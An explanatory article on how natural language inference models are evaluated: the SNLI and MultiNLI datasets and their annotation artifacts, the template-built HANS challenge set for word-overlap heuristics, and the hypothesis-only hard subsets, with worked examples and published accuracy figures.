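# What HANS and the hard SNLI and MultiNLI subsets measure in natural language inference models

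## Natural language inference, its two main datasets and their biases

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling how a premise sentence relates to a hypothesis sentence: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Two large English datasets became standard for training and testing NLI models: SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) and MultiNLI (the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both. Models came to score well on these datasets, and two later kinds of test examine how they do it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) formed the hard subsets from the ordinary test examples that a classifier got wrong when it received only the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*,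 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated a new test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), with many pairs that a model gets wrong if it merely matches words between the two sentences.

### The task and its three labels

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reproduces the instructions for SNLI's crowd workers, which include an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

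| Label | Hypothesis | Given the premise, the hypothesis is |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | definitely true |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | possibly true |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | definitely false |

"Definitely" has its everyday sense here, which is looser than a logician's. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish several relations that are all labelled entailment in NLI data. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, so the inference would hold for any other two adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" strongly suggests that some failed but does not strictly entail it, though an annotator may well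 accept the inference. The label records what typical annotators accept, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call "entailment by democracy". They point out that a model could therefore score well by reproducing common human errors. Even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with annotators, which is weaker than showing that its logic is sound.

Whether two sentences contradict each other also depends on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a premise that says a boat sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis that says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, but neutral if they describe different ones. Always assuming a single event leads to absurd results, because a sentence about a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. SNLI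 addressed this by having both sentences describe the same photograph, which settles most such cases, but not all.

### How the workers wrote the hypotheses

SNLI's premises are captions from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 of them for some 30,000 photographs. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read a caption without seeing the photograph and wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, an average of roughly 230 each.

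Workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, rather than labeling existing sentence pairs. This guarantees equal numbers of the three labels, but it also means that the habits workers fall into when they repeatedly invent false captions end up in the data, attached to the label "contradiction".

Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and used as the final label the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the pair's author. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority. Agreement was lowest for neutral, and people still disagree about that label. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. All five agreed on 105 of the pairs, and the majority label changed to entailment on 31. The sample is not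 typical of SNLI, since Riedler and colleagues chose two thirds of it from pairs whose label changes when the photo replaces the caption. Still, some "errors" on NLI data are surely cases where people disagree about the label.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued that SNLI was narrow because its captions describe concrete visual scenes and seldom involve time, belief or possibility. They also noted that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on it. For MultiNLI, they kept the method but drew the premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English. Using prompts adapted to the genre, 387 workers again wrote one hypothesis for each label, producing about 433,000 pairs.

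Five of MultiNLI's ten genres supply the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five, which include face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in evaluation. MultiNLI therefore has a matched evaluation set, which covers the training genres, and a mismatched set, which covers the other five.

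### Data splits and fine-tuning

Both datasets are divided into training, development and test data. Researchers fit a model to the training data, use the development data to choose settings and compare versions, and keep the test data for a final measurement. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing. MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 each for development and testing, and each set of 20,000 is half matched and half mismatched. No premise occurs in more than one part, so memorizing the training premises does not help a model on the test data. Four extra workers relabelled each development and test pair. Almost all training pairs keep the label the author was writing for.

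MultiNLI's test labels are not public. On the dataset's web page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman direct researchers to Kaggle competitions or to the leaderboard of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where a server scores their predictions. Many experiments do not use these servers. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), for instance, reports accuracy on the development sets because the labelled test sets are unavailable. When researchers do this, they may have used the same data to choose a model's settings and to calculate its final score.

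Most of the models in this literature are fine-tuned ones, and BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, developed at Google, is the standard example. Training has two stages:

1. In pretraining, the network processes books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words in all. Its main exercise is to predict words that the researchers have hidden. No NLI labels are involved.
2. In fine-tuning, the researchers join premise and hypothesis into one sequence, add a small output layer that gives a score to each of the three labels, and adjust all the network's weights on the labelled pairs. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data.

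The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI's matched test set and 85.9% on the mismatched one. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network twice with different random seeds produces somewhat different models, because the seed determines the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

### Bias, heuristic and annotation artifact

Papers on this subject use several words for what can go wrong, often interchangeably. Three of them are worth keeping apart.

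A **bias** is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. One example is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are equally common, about 95% of hypotheses with complete overlap are entailed. Bowman and colleagues built a classifier that used only how much the two sentences overlapped, how closely their phrases matched and how much they differed in length, not which words they contained. According to the results table on the dataset's home page, the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, it scored 50.4% on the test set, compared with about 34% for always guessing the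 most common label.

A **heuristic** is a rule that a model follows and that often, but not always, gives the right label. It differs from a bias, which is a property of the data that a particular model may never pick up. The heuristic that goes with word overlap is to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", for which the rule correctly gives entailment. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives entailment, which is now wrong. HANS targets this rule and two narrower versions of it.

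An **annotation artifact** is a bias that comes from the habits of crowd workers. The best-known example is negation. Crowd workers can quickly write a false caption by negating the true one. In an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a caption about a boy in a large pool becomes "Nobody is in a pool". In the data analysed in that paper, every hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" has the label contradiction.

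To find artifacts systematically, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when a word and a label occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of the label. Adding 100 to the raw counts first kept rare words from dominating the list. The words typical of entailment were generic ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which a worker gets by making "dog", "guitar" or "beach" less specific. Neutral hypotheses had modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", along with clauses of cause or purpose, which are easy ways to add a detail that the premise leaves open. Contradictions had "nobody" and "no", as well as "sleeping", which conflicts with nearly any activity, and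 "cat", presumably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The sample answers about the two dogs include "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers. The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

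Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so a model that benefits from artifacts must combine many of them. The artifacts don't make the labels wrong. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. But the data contain far too few hypotheses that use "nobody" without being contradictions for a model to learn that the word alone doesn't determine the label.

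Artifacts cannot always be separated from other biases. A sentence that restates another tends to share words with it, whoever wrote it. But Gururangan and colleagues suspect that many workers produced entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, and if so, the overlap bias is also partly an artifact.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution testing

An ordinary test set cannot reveal which rule a model follows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it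 had learned their positions. On test pictures with the original arrangement, a rule about position and a rule about shape gave identical scores.

Test data are in-distribution if the same process generated and selected both them and the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A random split of one dataset gives in-distribution test data, which share all the biases of the training data. For NLI, the useful kind of difference between training and test data is what *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) calls covariate shift. The distribution of input pairs x, written p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels y for a given pair, p(y|x), stays the same.

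A test set that differs from the training data does not necessarily reveal whether a model relies on biases. MultiNLI's mismatched set is out-of-distribution in genre, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same kind of instructions as the training hypotheses, and presumably with the same habits. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a neural network that was among the best on SNLI at the time, on MultiNLI, and it scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. These scores alone don't show whether the model generalized well across genres or relied on cues present in both sets. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that several question-answering datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution tests share the training data's shortcuts.

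A test for a specific bias therefore has to break the link between that bias and the label. Štefánik and colleagues write that this can be done by constructing new examples on which the shortcut fails or by selecting such examples from existing data. HANS uses templates to construct pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", which no crowd worker describing a photograph would have written, so Hupkes and colleagues class it as a generated shift. A hard subset is selected from the ordinary evaluation data, so its pairs have the same kind of premise as the rest of that data and hypotheses written by the same group of workers.

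HANS and the hard subsets are both out-of-distribution tests, but they differ from the training data in different ways. HANS combines an unfamiliar sentence style with the failure of the overlap heuristic. In the hard subsets, the style is familiar but the usual cues in the hypothesis are unhelpful or misleading. Cues that depend on comparing the two sentences, such as word overlap, may still work there, because the classifier used to select the examples had no access to the premise.

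## How HANS is built and scored

HANS is a challenge set, built so that its makers know in advance which examples a given heuristic will mislabel. McCoy and colleagues chose three heuristics, all of which predict entailment based on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. That label is correct for half of HANS's 30,000 pairs and wrong for the other half.

### The three heuristics

The lexical overlap heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic also requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent heuristic further requires that stretch to be a constituent, which is a complete phrase or clause in the premise's grammar. In a tree diagram of a sentence's grammar, a constituent is one node together with everything below it.

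The pairs in this table come from HANS, and the heuristic in the first column gives "entailment" for each one. The arrow points from premise to hypothesis.

| Heuristic | "Entailment" is correct | "Entailment" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
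| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Wherever the constituent heuristic applies, the subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics also apply, because a constituent is always an unbroken stretch of words from the premise, and such a stretch contains only the premise's words. The subsequence heuristic can apply where the constituent heuristic does not. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" form an unbroken stretch but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator danced. Only the lexical overlap heuristic covers "The lawyer visited the doctors", because that sentence is not an unbroken stretch of its premise.

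None of the three heuristics applies when the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise. HANS has no such pairs, so a model's score on it doesn't measure how well the model handles them.

### Why models might learn them

McCoy and colleagues had two reasons to expect trained models to use these heuristics, one of which was the training data. They searched MultiNLI's training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies and counted how often "entailment" was the right label.

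| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Without the subsequence cases, the overlap heuristic is right on 884 pairs and wrong on 189, an accuracy of 82%, so it is least reliable where the hypothesis rearranges or skips words.

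Even the 261 contradicting pairs may do little to keep a model from relying on the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a second shallow rule, answering "contradiction" when a negation disappears, and using the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 contradicting pairs against 2,158 that support the heuristic. One of the 128 has a premise about Enron executives who were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis that they "were free to exercise".

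The 261 contradicting pairs make up less than 0.07% of MultiNLI's training data, so a model that got every one wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. But the supporting pairs make up only about 0.5% of the data. A model probably learns a looser tendency to predict entailment more often when the sentences share more words. HANS tests that tendency at its extreme.

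McCoy and colleagues conjecture that other crowdsourced NLI datasets have the same imbalance, because contradicting pairs are scarce in MultiNLI even though it draws on many genres.

The other reason for choosing the three heuristics was that each suits a type of model that represents sentences in a particular way. A model that receives the words without their order can use little besides which words the two sentences share. One that processes the words from left to right might come to rely on runs of adjacent words, and one that takes a parse tree as input might rely on parts of the tree.

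### Subcases, templates and controls

McCoy and colleagues devised ten kinds of pair for each heuristic, five where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, which makes thirty subcases in all. A program generated 1,000 pairs for each subcase, so each heuristic has 10,000 pairs, half of them labelled entailment.

The HANS paper describes its thirty subcases as templates and prints one pattern for each, but some subcases have several. The generator code, *templates.py*, uses sixty numbered templates in total. The subcase that swaps subject and object has only one. The non-entailed subcase with relative clauses has twelve, because the clause can attach to the subject or the object and the hypothesis can recombine the nouns in different ways.

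Because the heuristics nest, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is a subsequence of its premise and that no hypothesis in the subsequence part is a constituent of its premise. Otherwise, many of the lexical overlap pairs could also have been constituent pairs, and a low score on that part might have come from the constituent heuristic alone.

Many of the subcases come in mirrored pairs with opposite labels. In the constituent part the difference often comes down to one word:

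- "The president remembered that the actors performed" entails that they performed, but with "said" in place of "remembered" it does not.
- "Because the banker ran" at the start of a premise entails that the banker ran, and "unless the banker ran" does not.
- "Certainly" leaves the rest of the sentence entailed, whereas "probably" does not.
- Two clauses that "and" joins are both entailed. With "or", neither is.

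HANS uses two further controls to rule out other explanations for a model's answers. The first keeps the hypotheses plausible. If HANS contained the premise "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without comparing it to the premise. The core nouns are therefore sixteen occupations and roles, such as "judge", "tourist" and "athlete", in the singular and the plural, and any of them can sensibly recommend, thank or avoid any other.

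The second control concerns verb frames, the kinds of phrase that can follow a verb. One subcase has premises like "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", which does not imply that the doctor believed the lawyer. To get this right, a model must handle a whole clause after "believed". The test would be unfair if the training data only contained phrases like "believed the man", so McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant frame in MultiNLI's training data. The generator has only three verbs for this subcase: "believed", "knew" and "heard".

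### Generating a pair

The template for swapping subject and object shows how the program works.

1. The premise has six numbered slots: 0 "the", 1 a noun, 2 a transitive verb, 3 "the", 4 a noun, 5 a full stop.
2. The program fills the open slots at random from its word lists, which hold 32 noun forms and 16 transitive verbs. Suppose it draws "senators", "mentioned" and "artist". The premise is then "The senators mentioned the artist."
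3. The template also lists the order of slots for the hypothesis, which is 3, 4, 2, 0, 1, 5. Reading off the same words in that order gives "The artist mentioned the senators."
4. The pair receives the label non-entailment, as does every other pair from this template.

The word lists allow 32 × 16 × 32 = 16,384 ways to fill this template, from which HANS needs 1,000.

For the subsequence heuristic, a template with a prepositional phrase works the same way. Its slots, numbered from 0, are "the", a noun, a preposition, "the", a noun, a verb phrase and a full stop. The hypothesis copies slots 3 to 6 unchanged. The program turns "The managers near the scientist resigned" into "The scientist resigned", which is a contiguous part of the premise but has the wrong subject.

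The grammar of each template determines the label, so no annotator has to judge individual pairs. This makes HANS easy to produce and its labels consistent, but a mistake in a template affects every pair generated from it. In the current code, one of the twelve relative-clause templates puts "the" twice in a row in the hypothesis. This would affect about 80 of the 30,000 pairs, too few to matter for the scores.

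### Merging three labels into two

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while a model trained on MultiNLI predicts one of three. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because it was often unclear which of the two applied. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is true, so the pair looks neutral. But most readers would assume from the premise that the actor did not help the judge, and by the loose standards of NLI annotation that could make the pair a contradiction.

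To score a model, McCoy and colleagues took the label it rated highest of the three, then counted neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) instead adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction first. The two methods disagree when entailment is the most probable label but has less than half of the probability. For example, if a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, its answer is entailment by the first method and non-entailment, with 60%, by the second. McCoy and colleagues found that their models almost always gave more than half of the probability to a single label. When they merged neutral and contradiction in the training data, the models still predicted entailment for almost every example.

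Merging neutral and contradiction into one label makes non-entailed pairs easier to get right, because two of the three possible answers count as correct. For example, a model gets full credit for labeling the premise "Probably the artists saw the authors" and the hypothesis "The artists saw the authors" a contradiction, although neutral is the better answer.

### What accuracy means with two labels

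Consider three models that pay no attention to their input:

| Model | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers entailment | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks one of the three labels at random | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Always answers neutral | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The random model answers entailment a third of the time and one of the other two labels two thirds of the time, which gives the accuracies in the second row. Since HANS has equal numbers of entailment and non-entailment pairs, the model's overall accuracy is (33.3 + 66.7) / 2 = 50%. Any model whose answers don't depend on the input also scores 50%, whatever mixture of labels it produces.

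Models that behave in completely different ways can therefore all score near 50% overall, and only the first row fits the three heuristics. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs alone would be no better as a summary, because the random model gets two thirds of them right and a model that never answers "entailment" gets them all right.

The missing information is how often a model answers "entailment". Write *A* for overall accuracy and *r* for the share of all HANS pairs that the model labels as entailment. Then

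accuracy on entailed pairs = *A* + *r* − ½

accuracy on non-entailed pairs = *A* − *r* + ½

Models with similar overall scores on HANS can give very different answers. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI both in the usual way and with an extra input, a graph of each sentence's meaning, written out as text, that records who did what to whom. Averaged over ten training runs, the ordinary models scored 52% on HANS and the models with graphs scored 47%. The ordinary models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs, while the models with graphs did so on only about 13%.

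By the formulas, the ordinary models got about 97% of the entailed pairs and 7% of the non-entailed pairs right, while the models with the graphs got about 10% and 84% right. The graphs had moved the models from nearly always answering "entailment" to nearly always answering "non-entailment", so the 84% alone would wrongly suggest that BERT had almost stopped relying on the overlap heuristic. Min and colleagues report that the models with the graphs rejected even "The bankers waited" as a consequence of "Clearly the bankers waited".

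Overall accuracy is still useful because a score above 50% means the model answers "entailment" more often on the entailed pairs than on the others, so it distinguishes them to some extent. But overall accuracy doesn't show which label the model favors, which is what the heuristics predict, so papers that use HANS need to report accuracy on each label.

### The first results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI alone. Three of them each represent sentences in one of the ways described above: Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the sentences without using their order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree. The fourth is the smaller version of BERT. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

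| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

DA, ESIM, SPINN and BERT all answered "entailment" for nearly every example, as a model using the lexical overlap heuristic would. The paper describes their performance on HANS as "substantially below chance", which is true of the non-entailed half. Over both halves, DA and ESIM scored 50%, SPINN 51% and BERT 55%.

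MultiNLI accuracy does not predict these results well. SPINN has the lowest MultiNLI score of the four models, but it did better than DA and ESIM on all three non-entailed parts of HANS and better than BERT on the subsequence part. McCoy and colleagues think its tree input may explain this. The subsequences in HANS are by design not constituents, so they never appear as units in SPINN's input. SPINN was also the least accurate on entailed constituent pairs, which is consistent with a weaker tendency to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is a clause in the premise.

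Some of DA's failures were unavoidable because it ignores word order. "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" are the same input to DA, so it can't label the second as not entailed by the first without also labeling the first as not entailed by itself. ESIM has access to word order but apparently didn't use it here.

The accuracy of SPINN and BERT varies widely between subcases, which their averages don't show. This table gives their accuracy on each kind of non-entailed pair, with an example of each.

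| Part | Example of a non-entailed pair | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 3% | 0% |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 0% |
| Overlap | The judge thanked the author who the actors saw. → The author thanked the actors. | 6% | 18% |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 1% | 25% |
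| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 1% | 39% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 3% | 0% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator danced. → The senator danced. | 5% | 1% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 9% | 2% |
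| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0% | 6% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 11% | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 2% | 0% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes waited. → The athletes waited. | 20% | 1% |
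| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 0% | 8% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1% | 22% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 29% | 50% |

BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, even though the premises are very simple sentences. Its results on passives show why accuracy must be checked on both labels, even within one construction. BERT was right on 100% of the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", but on 0% of the non-entailed ones. It labeled both kinds as entailment, so the perfect score isn't evidence that it understood the passive.

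BERT's best result on non-entailed pairs in the overlap part was 39%, on conjunctions. On entailed conjunctions its accuracy was only 77%, its lowest on any entailed subcase. It thus answered "entailment" on 77% of the pairs where that was right and on 61% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 16 points. With prepositional phrases, the figures were 100% and 75%, a gap of 25 points, so BERT told those pairs apart better even though it scored just 25% on the non-entailed ones. Much of its apparent success on conjunctions came from answering "non-entailment" more readily whenever a premise had this form.

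Conditionals give the clearest sign that BERT had learned something beyond overlap. It always accepted the clause after words like "because" as entailed, but accepted the clause after words like "if" and "unless" only half the time. The other clause in these conditional premises does not follow either. For example, "The doctors resigned unless the authors saw the students" leaves open whether the doctors resigned, yet BERT almost always accepted such clauses. It seems to have learned that the words right after "if" may not be entailed, without learning the rest of what a conditional means.

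Every constituent is also a subsequence, but this nesting does not predict which part of HANS is hardest. BERT scored 4% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 16% on the constituent ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the five subsequence constructions may be more difficult, since some of them are known to mislead human readers too. They also suggest that a model may follow the broader heuristic but make exceptions for certain constituents, such as clauses after "if".

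### A different design: editing existing pairs

Before HANS, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) also tried to catch models relying on shared words, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They sorted a sample of 100 errors from a strong MultiNLI model by likely cause and attributed 29% to word overlap. In some of these, the model labelled unrelated sentences with many words in common as entailment. In others, it labelled entailed hypotheses with few words from the premise as neutral.

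To test for this on a large scale, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The addition is always true, so it cannot change the label. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails the hypothesis together with something that is always true, and the same reasoning works for contradiction and neutral. The addition does change word overlap. With the premise "Tom is tall and thin", all three words of "Tom is tall" occur in the premise, but only five of the seven words in "Tom is tall and true is true" do.

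Accuracy fell for all six models that Naik and colleagues tested, from between 63.5% and 74.2% on the matched set to between 47.2% and 58.3% with the addition. The best model fell the most, from 74.2% to 47.2%. Wrong answers of "neutral" had made up 33% to 39% of each model's errors, but now made up at least 74% for five of the six. Naik and colleagues conclude that the models treat similar wording as a strong sign of entailment and default to neutral when the wording is less similar.

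This test and HANS both check whether a model relies on word overlap. Naik and colleagues lower the overlap without changing the label, so a model that relies on overlap makes errors on pairs that are entailed. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the label varies, so such a model makes errors on pairs that are not entailed. A model could fail either test and pass the other. For example, it might accept every hypothesis made of the premise's words but still handle hypotheses with new words well.

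The edited test uses natural premises from many genres and keeps all three labels, but its results are harder to interpret. In another test, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. This cannot reduce the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, but accuracy still dropped to between 48.0% and 63.7%. So at least some of the lost accuracy must come from the length or oddness of the added text. People had little trouble with the added text in the overlap test, where annotators' labels agreed with the original ones 91% of the time.

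A model can also learn to ignore a repeated phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained one of their simpler models on data that included a similar phrase, "and false is not true". Its accuracy on the matched examples with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its normal level. When they used "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%.

Editing also keeps the crowd workers' hypotheses and their annotation artifacts, so a model may still get many labels right from cues like negation. HANS's hypotheses contain no negation, and crowd workers did not write them to fit a label. However, HANS's unfamiliar style may lower scores for reasons unrelated to word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI correctly labeled 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with more than 80% word overlap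 in MultiNLI's development data.

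## How the hard subsets are made

A hard subset consists of the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so its contents depend on what that classifier can learn without the premises.

### What a hypothesis gives away about its label

For each premise, workers wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. If the three kinds looked alike, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis would be right about a third of the time. In the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts credits Leonid Keselman with observing in a 2016 course project that such classifiers do much better.

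Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. For MultiNLI they also included four-character strings and dropped words that occur fewer than ten times in the training data. The table gives test-set accuracy in per cent.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
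| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Two other classifiers gave similar results: a logistic regression on words and character strings, and a version of Decomposable Attention (DA) without the premise.

The cues behind these scores are the artifacts described earlier, such as negation, generic nouns, purpose clauses and length. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used to find the typical words, can also be written as

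PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

where p(label | word) is the share of the hypotheses containing the word that have the label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, report this share directly. In SNLI's training data, 99.7% of the hypotheses that contain "Nobody" are contradictions. Since a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the PMI before smoothing is log(0.997 / 0.333), or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. That is almost the maximum possible with three equally common labels, log 3.

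Adding 100 to each count barely changes the PMI of a common word but pulls that of a rare word towards zero. Among words that occur only in contradictions, one that occurs 5,000 times gets a PMI of 1.06, while one that occurs 50 times gets 0.25, because its counts of 50, 0 and 0 become 150, 100 and 100.

MultiNLI's cues are weaker, which fits fastText's lower accuracy there. Among fairly common words, the best single-word cue for entailment is "outdoors" in SNLI, at 78.8%, and "Several" in MultiNLI, at 54.7%. MultiNLI's premises don't all describe photographs, so its typical words are general ones like "some", "because" and "nothing". Hypothesis length is also less informative in MultiNLI.

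Short phrases are often better cues than single words. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on phrases of up to three words, allowing gaps between words, and it scored 64.4% on SNLI. With single words it scored 60.2%, and their own fastText classifier scored 67.2%. These phrases therefore account for about nine tenths of fastText's advantage over always giving the most common label.

Some of these cues would exist even if the workers had been more inventive. Potts points out that negation is people's best way to establish a relevant contradiction, so its link to the contradiction label has a basis in language. He still counts the link as an artifact, because one could build a dataset in which negation goes with the other labels, and people would have no trouble with it.

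### Sorting the evaluation data

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels of the training data, leaving out the premises.
2. Let it predict a label for each hypothesis in the evaluation data.
3. Compare the predictions with the correct labels. The pairs it got wrong form the hard subset, and the pairs it got right form the easy subset.

This example uses a much simpler classifier than fastText so that the steps can be followed by hand. The classifier uses only four words, and Liu and colleagues report how often each goes with its usual label in SNLI: "Nobody" (contradiction, 99.7%), "cats" (contradiction, 93.4%), "outdoors" (entailment, 78.8%) and "animal" (entailment, 68.5%). It predicts the usual label of the word with the highest percentage in the hypothesis, or "entailment" if none of the four appears. The five hypotheses below are invented for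 the premise "A man throws a ball for his dog on a beach."

| Hypothesis | Strongest cue | Prediction | Correct label | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal is outdoors. | outdoors | entailment | entailment | easy |
| Nobody is on the beach. | Nobody | contradiction | contradiction | easy |
| The man also owns two cats. | cats | contradiction | neutral | hard |
| An animal is riding in a car. | animal | entailment | contradiction | hard |
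| The dog catches the ball. | none | entailment | neutral | hard |

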